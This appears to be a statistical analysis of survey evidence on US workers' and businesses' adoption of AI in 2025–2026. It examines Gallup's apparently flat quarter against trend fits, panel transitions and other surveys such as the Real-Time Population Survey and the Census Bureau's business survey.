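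The February survey alone is enough to reject a plateau at 46%. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), an article on a South African news site, gave the survey's margin of error as 0.9 points. With the fourth-quarter survey's error included, the 95% interval for the four-point rise is about 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the most extreme rounding would lower the bottom of that range only to 1.7. In Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*, one percentage point represents about 1.6 million employees, so the seven-point rise from the fourth quarter to August means roughly 11 million more people using AI at work.

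In February, total AI use also rose more than frequent use, by four percentage points compared with two. Frequent use had previously grown more, which made it seem that workers who already used AI were using it more often but few others were starting.

Growth in AI use remained uneven across job levels and industries. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2025, frequent use had risen seven points among leaders and three among individual contributors, widening the gap between them from 21 points to 25. By August, Gallup found daily use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. At the end of 2025, daily use had been just under a third in technology and,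 as in August, 8% in the lowest industry.

After the fourth-quarter survey, TechRadar asked whether adoption was flatlining. After the next survey, it published *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*, which called 50% a "critical point". A tipping point usually means a level beyond which growth speeds up on its own, and Gallup's data provide no evidence that half the workforce is such a level. Total use grew more slowly after reaching it, by two points and then one. The article also reported that use was "up 21%" over three years, apparently mistaking the starting level for the increase. Total use was 21% in Gallup's first survey in 2023, so it had risen by 29 points.

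### The flat quarter in a longer trend

The three later surveys make it possible to check whether the fourth-quarter result was unusually low for the period as a whole. One simple way is to fit a straight line to the six quarterly results from the second quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between it and the results as small as possible. If t is the number of quarters since the second quarter of 2025, the line is

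total use = 41.2 + 2.57t

Total use therefore grew by an average of about 2.6 points a quarter, close to its pace between 2023 and the summer of 2025. The table compares each result with the line, in percentage points.

| Survey | Total use reported | Total use on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40 | 41.2 | −1.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 45 | 43.8 | +1.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 46 | 46.4 | −0.4 |
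| Q1 2026 | 50 | 49.0 | +1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 52 | 51.5 | +0.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 53 | 54.1 | −1.1 |

The fourth-quarter result is closer to the trend line than any of the others. Use looked flat that quarter mostly because the third-quarter result was high. Total use would have risen 2.6 points between the two surveys if it had followed the line, but Gallup reported a rise of only one point. The third-quarter result was 1.2 points above the line and the fourth-quarter result was 0.4 points below it, which accounts for the 1.6-point difference.

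A line fitted to only the other five surveys gives almost the same estimate for the fourth quarter, 46.5%. The fourth-quarter result is therefore not close to the line merely because it helped determine it.

The line does not rule out a brief pause, however. Gallup found 45% in August 2025 and 50% in February 2026. Steady growth between those surveys would have put the fourth-quarter figure at their midpoint, 47.5%, but it was 46%, or 1.5 points lower. The margin of error for that comparison is about 1.2 points, and rounding could reduce the shortfall to as little as half a point. Growth may have slowed for a few months and then caught up, or the fourth-quarter sample may have included slightly too few AI users.

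A straight line also fits these six surveys only roughly. Four of the results are at least a point away from it, which is about twice the typical sampling error in a single survey. The first and last results are below the line and three of the four between them are above it, as would be expected if growth had been fast at first and then slowed.

### Evidence of a slowdown

Quarterly gains shrank during 2026, from four points to two and then one. Annual growth in total use also fell, from 12 points in the year ending May 2026 to eight points in the year ending August.

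A parabola fits total use better than a straight line does. In the best-fitting one, total use grows by about four points a quarter at the start of the period and about one at the end. Quarterly growth fell by an estimated 0.6 points each quarter, with a margin of error of about 0.4 if all six surveys were about equally precise. In that case, the slowdown would be too large to attribute to sampling error.

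But that result depends heavily on the first survey, which found 40% in the second quarter of 2025. Without it, the estimated slowdown is only 0.3 points a quarter, with a margin of error of about 0.6. A straight line rising 2.2 points a quarter fits the remaining five surveys about as well as a curve. The evidence for a steady slowdown therefore comes largely from the five-point jump in the summer of 2025, which also made the following quarter look flat.

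The annual figures have the same weakness, because the two years compared share three of their four quarters. The year to May 2026 includes the summer of 2025, when total use rose five points. The year to August 2026 instead includes the summer of 2026, when total use rose one point. That four-point difference accounts for the entire fall in annual growth, from 12 points to eight.

Year-over-year growth, however, had hardly slowed by May 2026. Total use rose 13 points between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, and 12 points over the following year. The Common Sense called the 13-point rise the sharpest acceleration and raised the question of whether that pace would last. Half-year gains also depend on the starting point. Total use rose six points between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 and another six by the second quarter of 2026. Measured from one quarter later, the gains were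 five points and then three.

The falling number of non-users explains little of the slowdown within 2026. As a share of non-users in the previous survey, the increase in users fell from about 7% in February to 4% in May and 2% in August. These percentages would have stayed about the same if growth had slowed only because fewer people were left to start using AI. They measure net changes, so they do not show how many people started or stopped.

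Gallup's figures show that individual use of AI rose six points in the first half of 2026, the same increase as in the previous two quarters. Some descriptions therefore overstated the growth. The Common Sense called adoption "real and accelerating" in June, and Gallup used "accelerates" in the title of its midyear article on employee engagement. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, the release on the May survey, Kemp more accurately described individual use as having "risen steadily in the past year".

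### Slowing or stopping

The one-point rise in August 2026 is as ambiguous as the one at the end of 2025. If the August survey was about as precise as the earlier ones, the true change since May could have been from a slight fall to a rise of more than two points, so growth might have stopped over the summer without Gallup being able to detect it. A four-point rise immediately followed the previous one-point rise, which is a good reason not to read much into this one.

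The evidence of growth is clearer over longer periods. The three-point rise from February to August has a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.3 points, which would stay above zero even with the largest possible rounding error. Total use was therefore still growing at some point in those six months. The eight-point rise over the full year is almost certainly real. These surveys support continued growth, probably at a slower pace than in mid-2025, but they don't show whether it continued after May.

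The next survey should help show whether growth is continuing, slowing or over. Extending the straight line by one quarter gives about 57% for the fourth quarter of 2026, while extending the curve gives 54%. If growth stopped in August, the result should be close to 53%. Gallup could easily distinguish 57% from 53%, but 54% could mean either slow growth or none. If total use is now rising by one point a quarter, a comparison across two quarters would detect the rise about 80% of the time, and one across a full year almost always would. Gallup published its last fourth-quarter results in January, so the next may appear in January 2027.

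### Employers' adoption of AI

The share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI barely changed in late 2025, then grew quickly, outpacing individual use. The table gives employees' answers in percent. The May figures for "no" and "don't know" are approximate because Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) gave the first as a third and Kemp gave the second as one in five.

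| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 37 | 40 | 23 |
| Q4 2025 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| February 2026 | 41 | – | – |
| May 2026 | 47 | about 33 | about 20 |
| August 2026 | 49 | – | – |

The series starts in the third quarter of 2025 because Gallup added the "don't know" option then. Before that, employees could answer only yes or no, and Kemp explained that this encouraged those who didn't know to guess. Under that format, the share answering yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025.

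Gallup did not ask both versions of the question at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 44% to 37% came from the new "don't know" option and how much real growth that option concealed. If no employer adopted or dropped AI between May and August 2025, people who would otherwise have guessed yes make up 7 percentage points of the 23% who chose "don't know", and people who would have guessed no make up the other 16. But some employers probably did adopt AI during those months. If that would have raised the old measure to 47%, people who would otherwise have guessed yes make up 10 of the 23 points.

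Joining the two series can therefore be seriously misleading. The 44% for May 2025 includes people who guessed yes, while the 47% for May 2026 leaves out most such people, so the three-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much integration grew over the year. If about three in ten of the people who were unsure in May 2026 would have guessed yes to the old question, as in the first calculation above, that question would have produced about 53%, a rise of nine points instead of three.

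The six-point rise between February and May 2026 in the new series is far too large to be sampling error. It could still have come from employees learning about tools their employers already had, but Kemp argued against this because the share who didn't know had stayed at about one in five. Growing awareness should have moved people from "don't know" to "yes". Instead, the share answering "no" fell from about 39% to 33%, as one would expect if more employers had adopted AI.

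This is good evidence but not conclusive. An employee who wrongly answered "no" in February and then discovered the company's chatbot would also have switched to "yes", even though nothing had changed at the company. The "don't know" share can also stay level if some unsure employees learn that their employer has AI and an equal number who used to answer "no" become unsure. That share was slightly higher at first, at 23% in August 2025, so growing awareness may explain a few points of the rise since then. But awareness is unlikely to explain most of a six-point rise in three months, and adoption by employers is the more likely cause.

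The figures are shares of employees, not companies, although Gallup's running page also describes the 49% as a share of "U.S. organizations". A few large employers could therefore raise the figure considerably by introducing AI, even if most companies did nothing. Fewer employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI, and that share rose only from 22% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% by August 2026.

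So far, AI use has grown more slowly than integration. Between February and August 2026, integration rose eight points, while total use rose three and frequent use four. Some of the employees whose organizations brought in AI had probably been using it already, which is consistent with the difference between total use and integration falling from eight points at the end of 2025 to four in August. Other employees gained access to AI tools but did not use them. People may also take more than a few months to start using a new tool, in which case the August survey would not yet reflect the full effect of the spring's adoption.

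## Whether growth came from existing users or new ones

The share of employees who used AI frequently rose from 23% in August 2025 to 32% a year later. Those who said in early 2026 that AI use was deepening assumed that the additional frequent users had already been using AI occasionally. Kemp began the fourth-quarter release by writing that employees "already using" AI had used it slightly more often. Percentages for the whole workforce can't establish this, because they don't show how particular people's use changed.

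### Movement behind a flat total

Government statisticians face the same problem with unemployment, which can fall because people found work or because they left the labor force. The number of people with jobs usually changes little from month to month, but according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, millions of people move between employment and unemployment each month, and millions more enter or leave the labor force. The bureau can tell why unemployment fell because it interviews about three-quarters of the households in its survey two months in a row and compares each member's status in the two months.

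Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, distinguish *gross change*, which counts everyone who changed, from *net change*, which is what remains after opposite changes cancel out. A survey that draws a new sample each time can measure only net change. Gallup often questions the same people again, but its releases give only the percentages for each survey, so readers see only net change. The percentage of workers using AI could therefore stay flat even if many people started using it, as long as about as many stopped.

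### Splitting the growth into breadth and depth

The published percentages do allow a cruder split. Frequent use, F, equals total use, T, multiplied by the share of total users who are frequent, s. F can therefore grow because T grew (breadth) or because s grew (depth):

change in F = (change in T × average s) + (change in s × average T)

Each average is the mean of the values at the start and end of the period, so the two parts add up exactly to the change in F. Using the starting values instead would leave a small remainder.

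From the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 45% to 46%, and the share who used it frequently rose from 23% to 26%. Frequent users therefore grew from 51.1% to 56.5% of all users. Of the 3-point rise in frequent use, about 0.5 points came from the increase in total use (1 point × 0.538, the average proportion of users who were frequent). The other 2.5 points or so came from the higher proportion of frequent users (0.054 × 45.5, the average percentage of employees who used AI).

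By August 2026, total use had risen another seven points, to 53%, and 60.4% of users (32/53) were frequent users. Growth in total use accounted for about 4.1 points of the six-point rise in frequent use (7 × 0.585), and the increase in the share of users who were frequent users accounted for about 1.9 (0.0386 × 49.5).

The table also covers the full year and the period before the flat quarter. All figures are in percentage points, and the ranges in parentheses show how much rounding in Gallup's percentages could change each result.

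| Period | Rise in frequent use | From breadth | From depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 to Q3 2025 | 12 | 12.4 (11.4 to 13.5) | −0.4 (−2.2 to 1.3) |
| Q3 to Q4 2025 | 3 | 0.5 (0 to 1.1) | 2.5 (0.9 to 4.0) |
| Q4 2025 to Q3 2026 | 6 | 4.1 (3.4 to 4.8) | 1.9 (0.3 to 3.5) |
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 9 | 4.5 (3.8 to 5.1) | 4.5 (3.0 to 6.1) |

Until August 2025, essentially all the growth in frequent use came from breadth (more employees using AI) rather than depth (a larger share of users using it frequently). In the fourth quarter, depth would account for nearly half of the increase even under the least favorable rounding, with total use rising from 44.5% to 46.5% and frequent use from 23.5% to 25.5%. In Makridis's less rounded figures, for employees aged 20 to 65, depth contributed 2.3 of the 2.7 points. After the fourth quarter, breadth accounts for at least half of the growth, however the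 figures were rounded.

Sampling error could shift the depth estimates for the fourth quarter and the period after it by about one point either way, if the August 2026 survey was about as precise as the earlier ones. Depth almost certainly increased in the fourth quarter and probably increased in 2026 too.

The fourth quarter looks even more unusual when compared with the next survey. In Makridis's figures, total use rose from 43.8% in the fourth quarter to 48.7% in February 2026, and breadth accounts for all of the growth in frequent use over that period. Occasional use fell from 20.7% to 18.8% in the fourth quarter, then rose to 21.3% in February. Chance could explain part of the fall. If occasional use had been 21% in November, with frequent use unchanged, breadth would have contributed 1.6 points of the fourth-quarter rise and depth 1.1. A sample with slightly too few occasional users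 would therefore have been enough to make the growth look like deepening.

The split also compares groups and does not track individual employees. In the fourth quarter, 26% of employees were frequent users and 20% were occasional users. If occasional users equal to 4% of employees stopped using AI and nobody else changed, frequent users would rise from 57% to 62% of all users. Under the formula, depth would add about 2.4 points and breadth would subtract the same amount, although nobody was using AI more. New users who start out using AI every day also raise depth.

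### Following the same workers

Makridis used Gallup Panel data to follow 33,743 individual workers across six surveys between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Few workers answered all six surveys. The average was about 2.4, and 63% answered at least two. The data contain about 79,000 responses, or roughly 13,000 per survey, somewhat more than the 10,000 a quarter the paper gives elsewhere.

Gallup, where Makridis works, owns the data, so other researchers need the company's permission to check the results. Gallup also sells workplace services to employers. That commercial interest is more relevant to the paper's main subject, how managers affect AI use, than to its count of workers who moved between levels of use. Makridis also used workers' repeated answers in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* to compare the same workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI at different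 times.

Makridis matched each worker's answer about AI use to the same worker's answer in the previous survey, which produced 46,067 comparisons. The table shows what percentage of each group stayed in it or moved to another by the next survey. Non-use includes people who used AI once a year or less.

| Level of use in the earlier survey | Non-use in the later survey | Occasional use in the later survey | Frequent use in the later survey |
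|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | 75.4 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Occasional use | 17.5 | 54.6 | 27.9 |
| Frequent use | 7.1 | 15.5 | 77.3 |

Similar shares of frequent users and non-users, more than three-quarters of each, were in the same group at the next survey. Only a little over half of occasional users remained occasional users, and those who changed were more likely to become frequent users than to stop using AI. Nearly a quarter of non-users had started using AI by the next survey, and about a third of these new users were already using it frequently.

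The paper also gives an adoption rate of 13.5% and a cessation rate of 5.5%. These are shares of all 46,067 comparisons, so they are much lower than the chance that a given non-user started or a given user stopped. About 2.5 people started using AI for every one who stopped. Some of the starters had probably used AI before. Someone who used it in 2024, stopped, and started again in 2025 counts once as stopping and once as starting.

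Of the workers who appear at least twice, 43% changed groups at least once. Some of those changes were probably inconsistent answers rather than real changes in use. An accountant who uses a chatbot once a week might pick "a few times a month" in August and "a few times a week" in November, which would count as a move from occasional to frequent use. Such errors inflate the number of moves in both directions, but they distort the difference between those numbers much less.

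### Makridis's conclusion and its limits

Makridis concludes that growth after 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. About one in five occasional users had become frequent users by the 2024 survey, one in three by the second quarter of 2025 and one in four by the first quarter of 2026. Non-users became occasional or frequent users at comparatively stable rates. Makridis therefore describes the spread of AI to new people as having "largely saturated by mid-2025".

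The panel is good evidence that many existing users were using AI more often. Changes within industries and occupations also support this. Makridis compared the average of the second and third quarters of 2025 with the average of the next two quarters. In technology, frequent use rose by nine or ten points while occasional use fell by about five, as would happen if many occasional users had become frequent users. Occasional use was flat or falling in nearly every occupation, and frequent use rose in most of them. In retail, however, both kinds of use rose.

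The evidence for saturation is much weaker. If non-users kept starting to use AI at a stable rate, AI was still spreading, although the number of new users would gradually fall as fewer non-users remained. In Makridis's own figures, total use rose from 39.2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 48.7% in the first quarter of 2026, after the supposed saturation. Applying the formula above to those three quarters gives five points of growth in frequent use from breadth and 3.4 from depth.

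The rates also cover different lengths of time. The one-in-five and one-in-three figures each cover about a year, because Gallup asked about AI only once a year until 2025, while the one-in-four figure covers a single quarter. Makridis describes the change from one in three to one in four as a moderation, but one in four over three months is a faster pace than one in three over a year. Similarly, the rates for non-users were stable, but if as many of them started using AI in three months as had previously started in a year, adoption had sped up. The real difference in pace is smaller than these rates suggest, because inconsistent answers look like changes in use however short the interval, but the published rates don't show a slowdown.

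Makridis attributes the continued rise in frequent use to a growing pool of occasional users, so that a steady share of them moving up to frequent use meant a larger number of people each time. That fits the period up to mid-2025, when occasional use doubled from 9.7% to 20.2%. It fits the following quarters less well, because occasional use stayed between 18.8% and 21.3%. The explanation also depends on new people starting to use AI, since the pool could not have grown without them.

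The published rates can also be used to estimate where new frequent users came from. They imply that about 55% of the comparisons began with a non-user, 22% with an occasional user and 23% with a frequent user. For every 1,000 comparisons, the estimated movements into and out of frequent use were:

| Other group | Moved into frequent use | Moved out of frequent use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users | 62 | 36 | 26 |
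| Non-users | 46 | 16 | 30 |

More new frequent users had been occasional users (62 of 108) than non-users, as Makridis found. But many frequent users went back to occasional use, while few stopped altogether. After subtracting these movements, the two groups contributed about equally, given the rounding in the published rates. The calculation combines all the surveys, but at least 36,000 of the comparisons end in 2025 or 2026, so it mostly describes the period in which the paper says growth came from existing users.

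These average rates can't be applied directly to a single quarter. Applied to the workforce of August 2025, they imply that total use would have risen almost nine points by the fourth quarter, but Makridis reports a rise of only 0.8 points. One likely reason for the gap is that some of the comparisons span a year. Another is that people who keep answering Gallup's surveys may take up AI faster than those who answer once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a similar problem with its own figures on movement, which it stopped publishing continuously after 1952 because they did not agree with its monthly totals. Its researchers later developed methods to reconcile the two.

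The rates still allow a rough estimate for the flat quarter. If users stopped at the average rates, about 5% of employees stopped using AI between August and November 2025, and about 6% must have started for total use to rise by 0.8 points. The true numbers could be considerably lower, because people have less time to stop in three months than in a year. But the flat total could mean that almost nobody started only if almost nobody stopped, and nothing in the panel suggests that so few users stopped.

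### Why the number of occasional users stayed level

Gallup's published figures cover two surveys more than the panel study does. They divide employees as follows, in percent.

| Survey | Use AI once a year or less | Occasional users | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Q4 2025 | 54 | 20 | 26 |
| Q1 2026 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Q2 2026 | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| Q3 2026 | 47 | 21 | 32 |

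Over the year, frequent use rose nine points and non-use fell eight, while occasional use stayed between 20% and 22%. Each figure for occasional use is the difference between two rounded percentages and could be off by up to a point, so the small changes may be due to rounding.

If existing users had supplied all the growth in frequent use and nobody had replaced them, occasional users would have fallen from 22% of employees to 13%. That did not happen, so either new users replaced those who moved up, or most new frequent users skipped occasional use and existing users supplied little of the growth. The panel shows that people became frequent users by both routes. About two-thirds of those who started using AI were occasional users at first, and more than a quarter of occasional users were frequent users by the next survey.

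The share of employees who use AI occasionally can stay steady while people move in and out of that group. In Makridis's figures, 18.8% of employees were occasional users in the fourth quarter of 2025, and about one in four of them became frequent users by February. At most 14.1% of employees could therefore have been occasional users in both surveys. Since 21.3% were occasional users in February, at least a third of that group had not been occasional users in November. Some had been frequent users, but in the panel as a whole, more than twice as many people entered occasional use from non-use as from frequent use.

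This also explains how Makridis could attribute growth to existing users while the split into breadth and depth attributes much of it to new ones. For example, a payroll clerk might have used no AI in 2024, tried a chatbot a few times in spring 2025, and been using it every day by February 2026. The panel compares each survey with the one before, so it records the clerk as an existing user who moved from occasional to frequent use. A comparison of 2024 with 2026 would count the clerk as a new user.

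New users account for more of the growth over longer periods. In Makridis's figures, frequent use rose from 12.1% in 2024 to 27.4% in early 2026. New users account for about two-thirds of that increase, though many of them must have used AI occasionally before using it frequently.

New people were therefore starting to use AI while existing users were using it more often, and many workers did first one and then the other. More frequent use by existing users mattered more in the fourth quarter of 2025, and new users mattered more over the next three surveys. If AI stopped reaching new people while existing users kept increasing their use, occasional use would fall steadily and total use would stay level. Gallup's figures fit that pattern for one quarter, at the end of 2025, but occasional use was back at 22% in the next survey.

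## What other surveys show

If AI adoption stalled across the United States in the fall of 2025, other surveys from those months should also show it. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming survey workers, as Gallup does, in their quarterly Real-Time Population Survey (RPS). *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on six more surveys of workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Two other surveys cover businesses. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers employers of all sizes, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty covers senior executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares the RPS with the two business surveys.

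| Survey | Who answers | Question | Answers per survey | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | About 3,500 | 41% of workers |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers aged 18 and over | The same | About 4,200 | Mid-to-high 30s, in percent of workers |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses with employees | Whether the business used AI in the last two weeks | About 20,000 | 18% of businesses |
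| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Which of seven kinds of AI technology the firm uses | 1,032 | Firms employing 78% of workers |

### Growth in the Real-Time Population Survey

In the RPS, the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 37.4% in August 2025 to 40.7% in November, the largest quarterly gain in the series (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The RPS question is narrower than Gallup's because it covers only generative AI, meaning programs that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The changes in the table come from unrounded figures.

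| Survey | Use generative AI for work (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3 | – |
| November 2024 | 31.0 | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7 | +1.7 |
| May 2025 | 35.1 | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4 | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 40.7 | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4 | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2 | +1.8 |

In mid-November 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a page that tracks several surveys, still listed the May RPS result as the latest. The RPS therefore can't yet confirm the small gain that Gallup found in the summer of 2026.

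The RPS has a much smaller sample than Gallup's. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports nearly 14,000 workers over four surveys, or about 3,500 in each. With simple random samples of that size, the 3.4-point gain would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points. If weighting adds as much error as it does in Gallup's survey, the margin is about 3.5 points, and even this gain could be due to chance.

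Gallup's "flat" quarter and the RPS's record gain conflict less than they seem to. The 95% interval for Gallup's change is −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the narrower of the two RPS intervals is 1.1 to 5.7 points. If both surveys measured the same thing, a true rise of about two points would fit both intervals.

Gallup's survey and the RPS agree closely over longer periods. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, total use rose six points in Gallup's survey and 5.7 in the RPS. Between August 2025 and May 2026, it rose seven points in Gallup's and 7.8 in the RPS. In Gallup's survey, most of the growth in the second half of 2025 came during the summer, while the RPS found more of it in the fall. Fairly steady growth would produce this difference if Gallup's August sample happened to include slightly too many AI users.

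The industry results are similar too. Allen reports that 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with Gallup's 64% and 62% for AI in general. In manufacturing, the RPS shows a 14.5-point rise in a year, to about 40%. Gallup's three-point rise in manufacturing between August and November was too small to be sure of. The RPS figure covers a longer period and is probably based on only a few hundred manufacturing workers, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

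The early RPS results show that a weak quarter can be followed by sustained growth. Use fell from 33.3% to 31.0% between August and November 2024, which looked more like the end of growth than Gallup's one-point rise a year later. It then rose in each of the next six quarters, by 14.2 points in all. The drop was small enough to be due to chance, especially after allowing for weighting. It does not appear to reflect a regular autumn decline, since the largest gain in the series came in the same months of 2025.

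### How heavily workers use generative AI

The RPS also measures depth of use, where its results differ from Gallup's. Allen gives the following figures, as percentages of employed adults. The 2024 figures for weekly and daily use are calculated from the 2025 figures and the annual changes.

| Use of generative AI for work | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0 | 40.7 |
| At least once in the last week | 26.3 | 35.2 |
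| Every day in the last week | 9.1 | 12.0 |

The 12% for daily use matches Gallup's figure for the same quarter. But daily users made up about 29% of all users in both years, so daily use grew only because more people used generative AI. The share of users who had used it in the past week rose only from 85% to 86%. In Gallup's survey, by contrast, daily users rose from 20% of all users in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% in the fourth.

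These results don't necessarily conflict. The RPS comparison covers a full year, so it could miss a decline in the daily share early in the year followed by a recovery in the fall. A stable average can also hide deeper use among experienced users if new users, who tend to start with light use, keep joining. Consistent with this, the RPS economists found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks.

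Hours are a better measure of depth than days, because daily use can be light or heavy. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports three RPS measures:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
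| Work hours saved by generative AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The FRED Blog says the figures for hours cover "roughly" the same period as those for weekly use. If the periods match exactly, assisted hours rose 54% while the share of workers using generative AI rose 36%. In that case, the average user's assisted hours rose by about 13%, and most of the increase in total hours came from growth in the number of users. If the hours series starts one quarter later, when fewer people used generative AI, the increase per user is only about 5%.

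Hours saved rose by about 38%, almost exactly as much as the number of users, so the average user saved about the same share of working time as before. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, and the published shares are small enough for rounding to matter. There is therefore only modest evidence of deeper use. It also covers nearly two years, so it can't show whether use deepened unusually fast in late 2025, as it did in Gallup's figures.

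### A survey that shows a fall

Hartley and colleagues provide the main evidence of a plateau outside Gallup. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* cited an earlier version of the Hartley paper as finding that 46% of respondents used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at work by June or July 2025. The July 2026 version puts adoption at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30s and describes it as "plateauing". Together, the two versions imply that adoption fell by roughly seven to 11 percentage points in half a year, when both Gallup and the RPS found growth.

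Sampling error is too small to explain such a fall. The six surveys had 25,146 respondents in total, or about 4,200 each. At that size, a change between two surveys would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, or three after a typical allowance for weighting.

A change in the question is also an unlikely explanation. Hartley and colleagues copied the question about using generative AI at work from the RPS, and they describe the questionnaires for the earlier surveys as nearly identical to the latest one. The main difference is that in March 2026 they asked respondents how likely they were to lose their jobs to AI before asking about using AI at work. Everyone who had heard of generative AI answered the question about job loss. Worrying about being replaced might change how some people answer the next question, but the new order could not have affected the results for 2025.

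Changes in the sample are harder to rule out as an explanation. Hartley and colleagues drew respondents at random from the pool of Dynata, a commercial supplier of survey participants, and that pool may differ from the workforce and change over time. They weighted the results to match the workforce by age, sex, race and education, but not by income or occupation. Adoption ranged from about 20% among people earning less than $50,000 to nearly 50% among those earning more than $200,000, so a change in the mix of incomes could affect the total. But replacing a tenth of the sample with people from the other end of that range would change the total by only about three points, and a ten-point fall would require replacing a third.

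Another difference is that Hartley and colleagues include workers over 65, while the RPS does not. If these workers were 7% of the total and none used generative AI, including them would lower the RPS figure for November 2025 from 40.7% to about 38%. That could explain most of the difference between the two surveys at the end of the year. The age difference could explain a fall over time only if the number of respondents over 65 rose sharply. That is possible because weighting fixes the share of people aged 55 and over but not the share over 65.

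The most plausible explanation is a revision to the estimates. The earlier version reported 30.1% for December 2024, 43.2% for March and April 2025, and 45.9% for June and July. The July 2026 version reports that adoption reached about 30% by the end of March 2025 and then stabilized in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, which does not fit the earlier summer figure of 45.9%. But a footnote in the newer version refers to a "late-2025 decline in measured adoption", so the revision may not explain all of the fall.

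The total number of users also suggests a change in method. About 7,500 of the 25,146 respondents, or 30%, used generative AI at work. If the six surveys were the same size and the first three had found 30.1%, 43.2% and 45.9%, the other three would have to average only 20%, far below the mid-to-high 30s. Weighting could explain some of this difference, and so could respondents without jobs, since the questionnaire does not screen out people who are retired or unemployed. But the earlier percentages and the later total are still hard to reconcile.

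The RPS also suggests that 46% was too high. Its figures for the same question were 35.1% in May 2025 and 37.4% in August, about ten points lower. By the end of the year, the RPS was the higher of the two surveys by a few points. Hartley and colleagues describe their levels as broadly consistent with the RPS.

They connect the late-2025 decline to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". Searches are a poor guide to use at work because people can open ChatGPT from a bookmark or an app, or use AI inside a word processor, without searching for it. The search figures also include students and others who use these tools outside work.

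The Stanford page lists the survey by Hartley and colleagues as the only one of three in which use at work decreased, and it cites the January 2026 version of their paper. If the decrease comes mainly from a revision, their survey still gives some evidence of a leveling off in the second half of 2025. But that evidence is weak, because the RPS used the same question in the same months and showed growth.

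### What businesses reported

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses is one possible check on Gallup's, since it is large and appears every two weeks. Each year, the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses, divides them into six groups, and contacts each group every 12 weeks. About 20,000 businesses responded to each survey in late 2025.

Until that fall, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Allen found that the share answering yes rose 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, but growth slowed in the second quarter. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the last result at about 10%. The slowdown came just before the summer in which Gallup found a five-point rise, not during Gallup's flat quarter, and AI use at financial firms kept growing through it.

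The investment company Apollo Global Management used the same data in September 2025 for a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a copy of the chart in which adoption by companies with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% during the summer. The chart prompted talk of a reversal several months before Gallup's release did.

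The U.S. Census Bureau's survey can't show what happened next. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), a federal government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, 2025, the day Gallup's fourth-quarter survey ended. When the Census Bureau's survey resumed on November 17, it asked whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers a shop that makes furniture by hand but uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

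When asked the new question, about 18% of businesses said they used AI at the end of 2025. Combining the old and new results would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in the quarter when Gallup's total was flat. Allen found that the increase from the old series to the new one ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction could join the two series.

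Since then, adoption by businesses has grown, and the growth has sped up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census Bureau's results, gives a national rate of 17.3% for the two weeks ending November 16, 2025, and 24.6% for those ending October 4, 2026. An average of six surveys is more reliable than a single result because it includes each group of businesses once.

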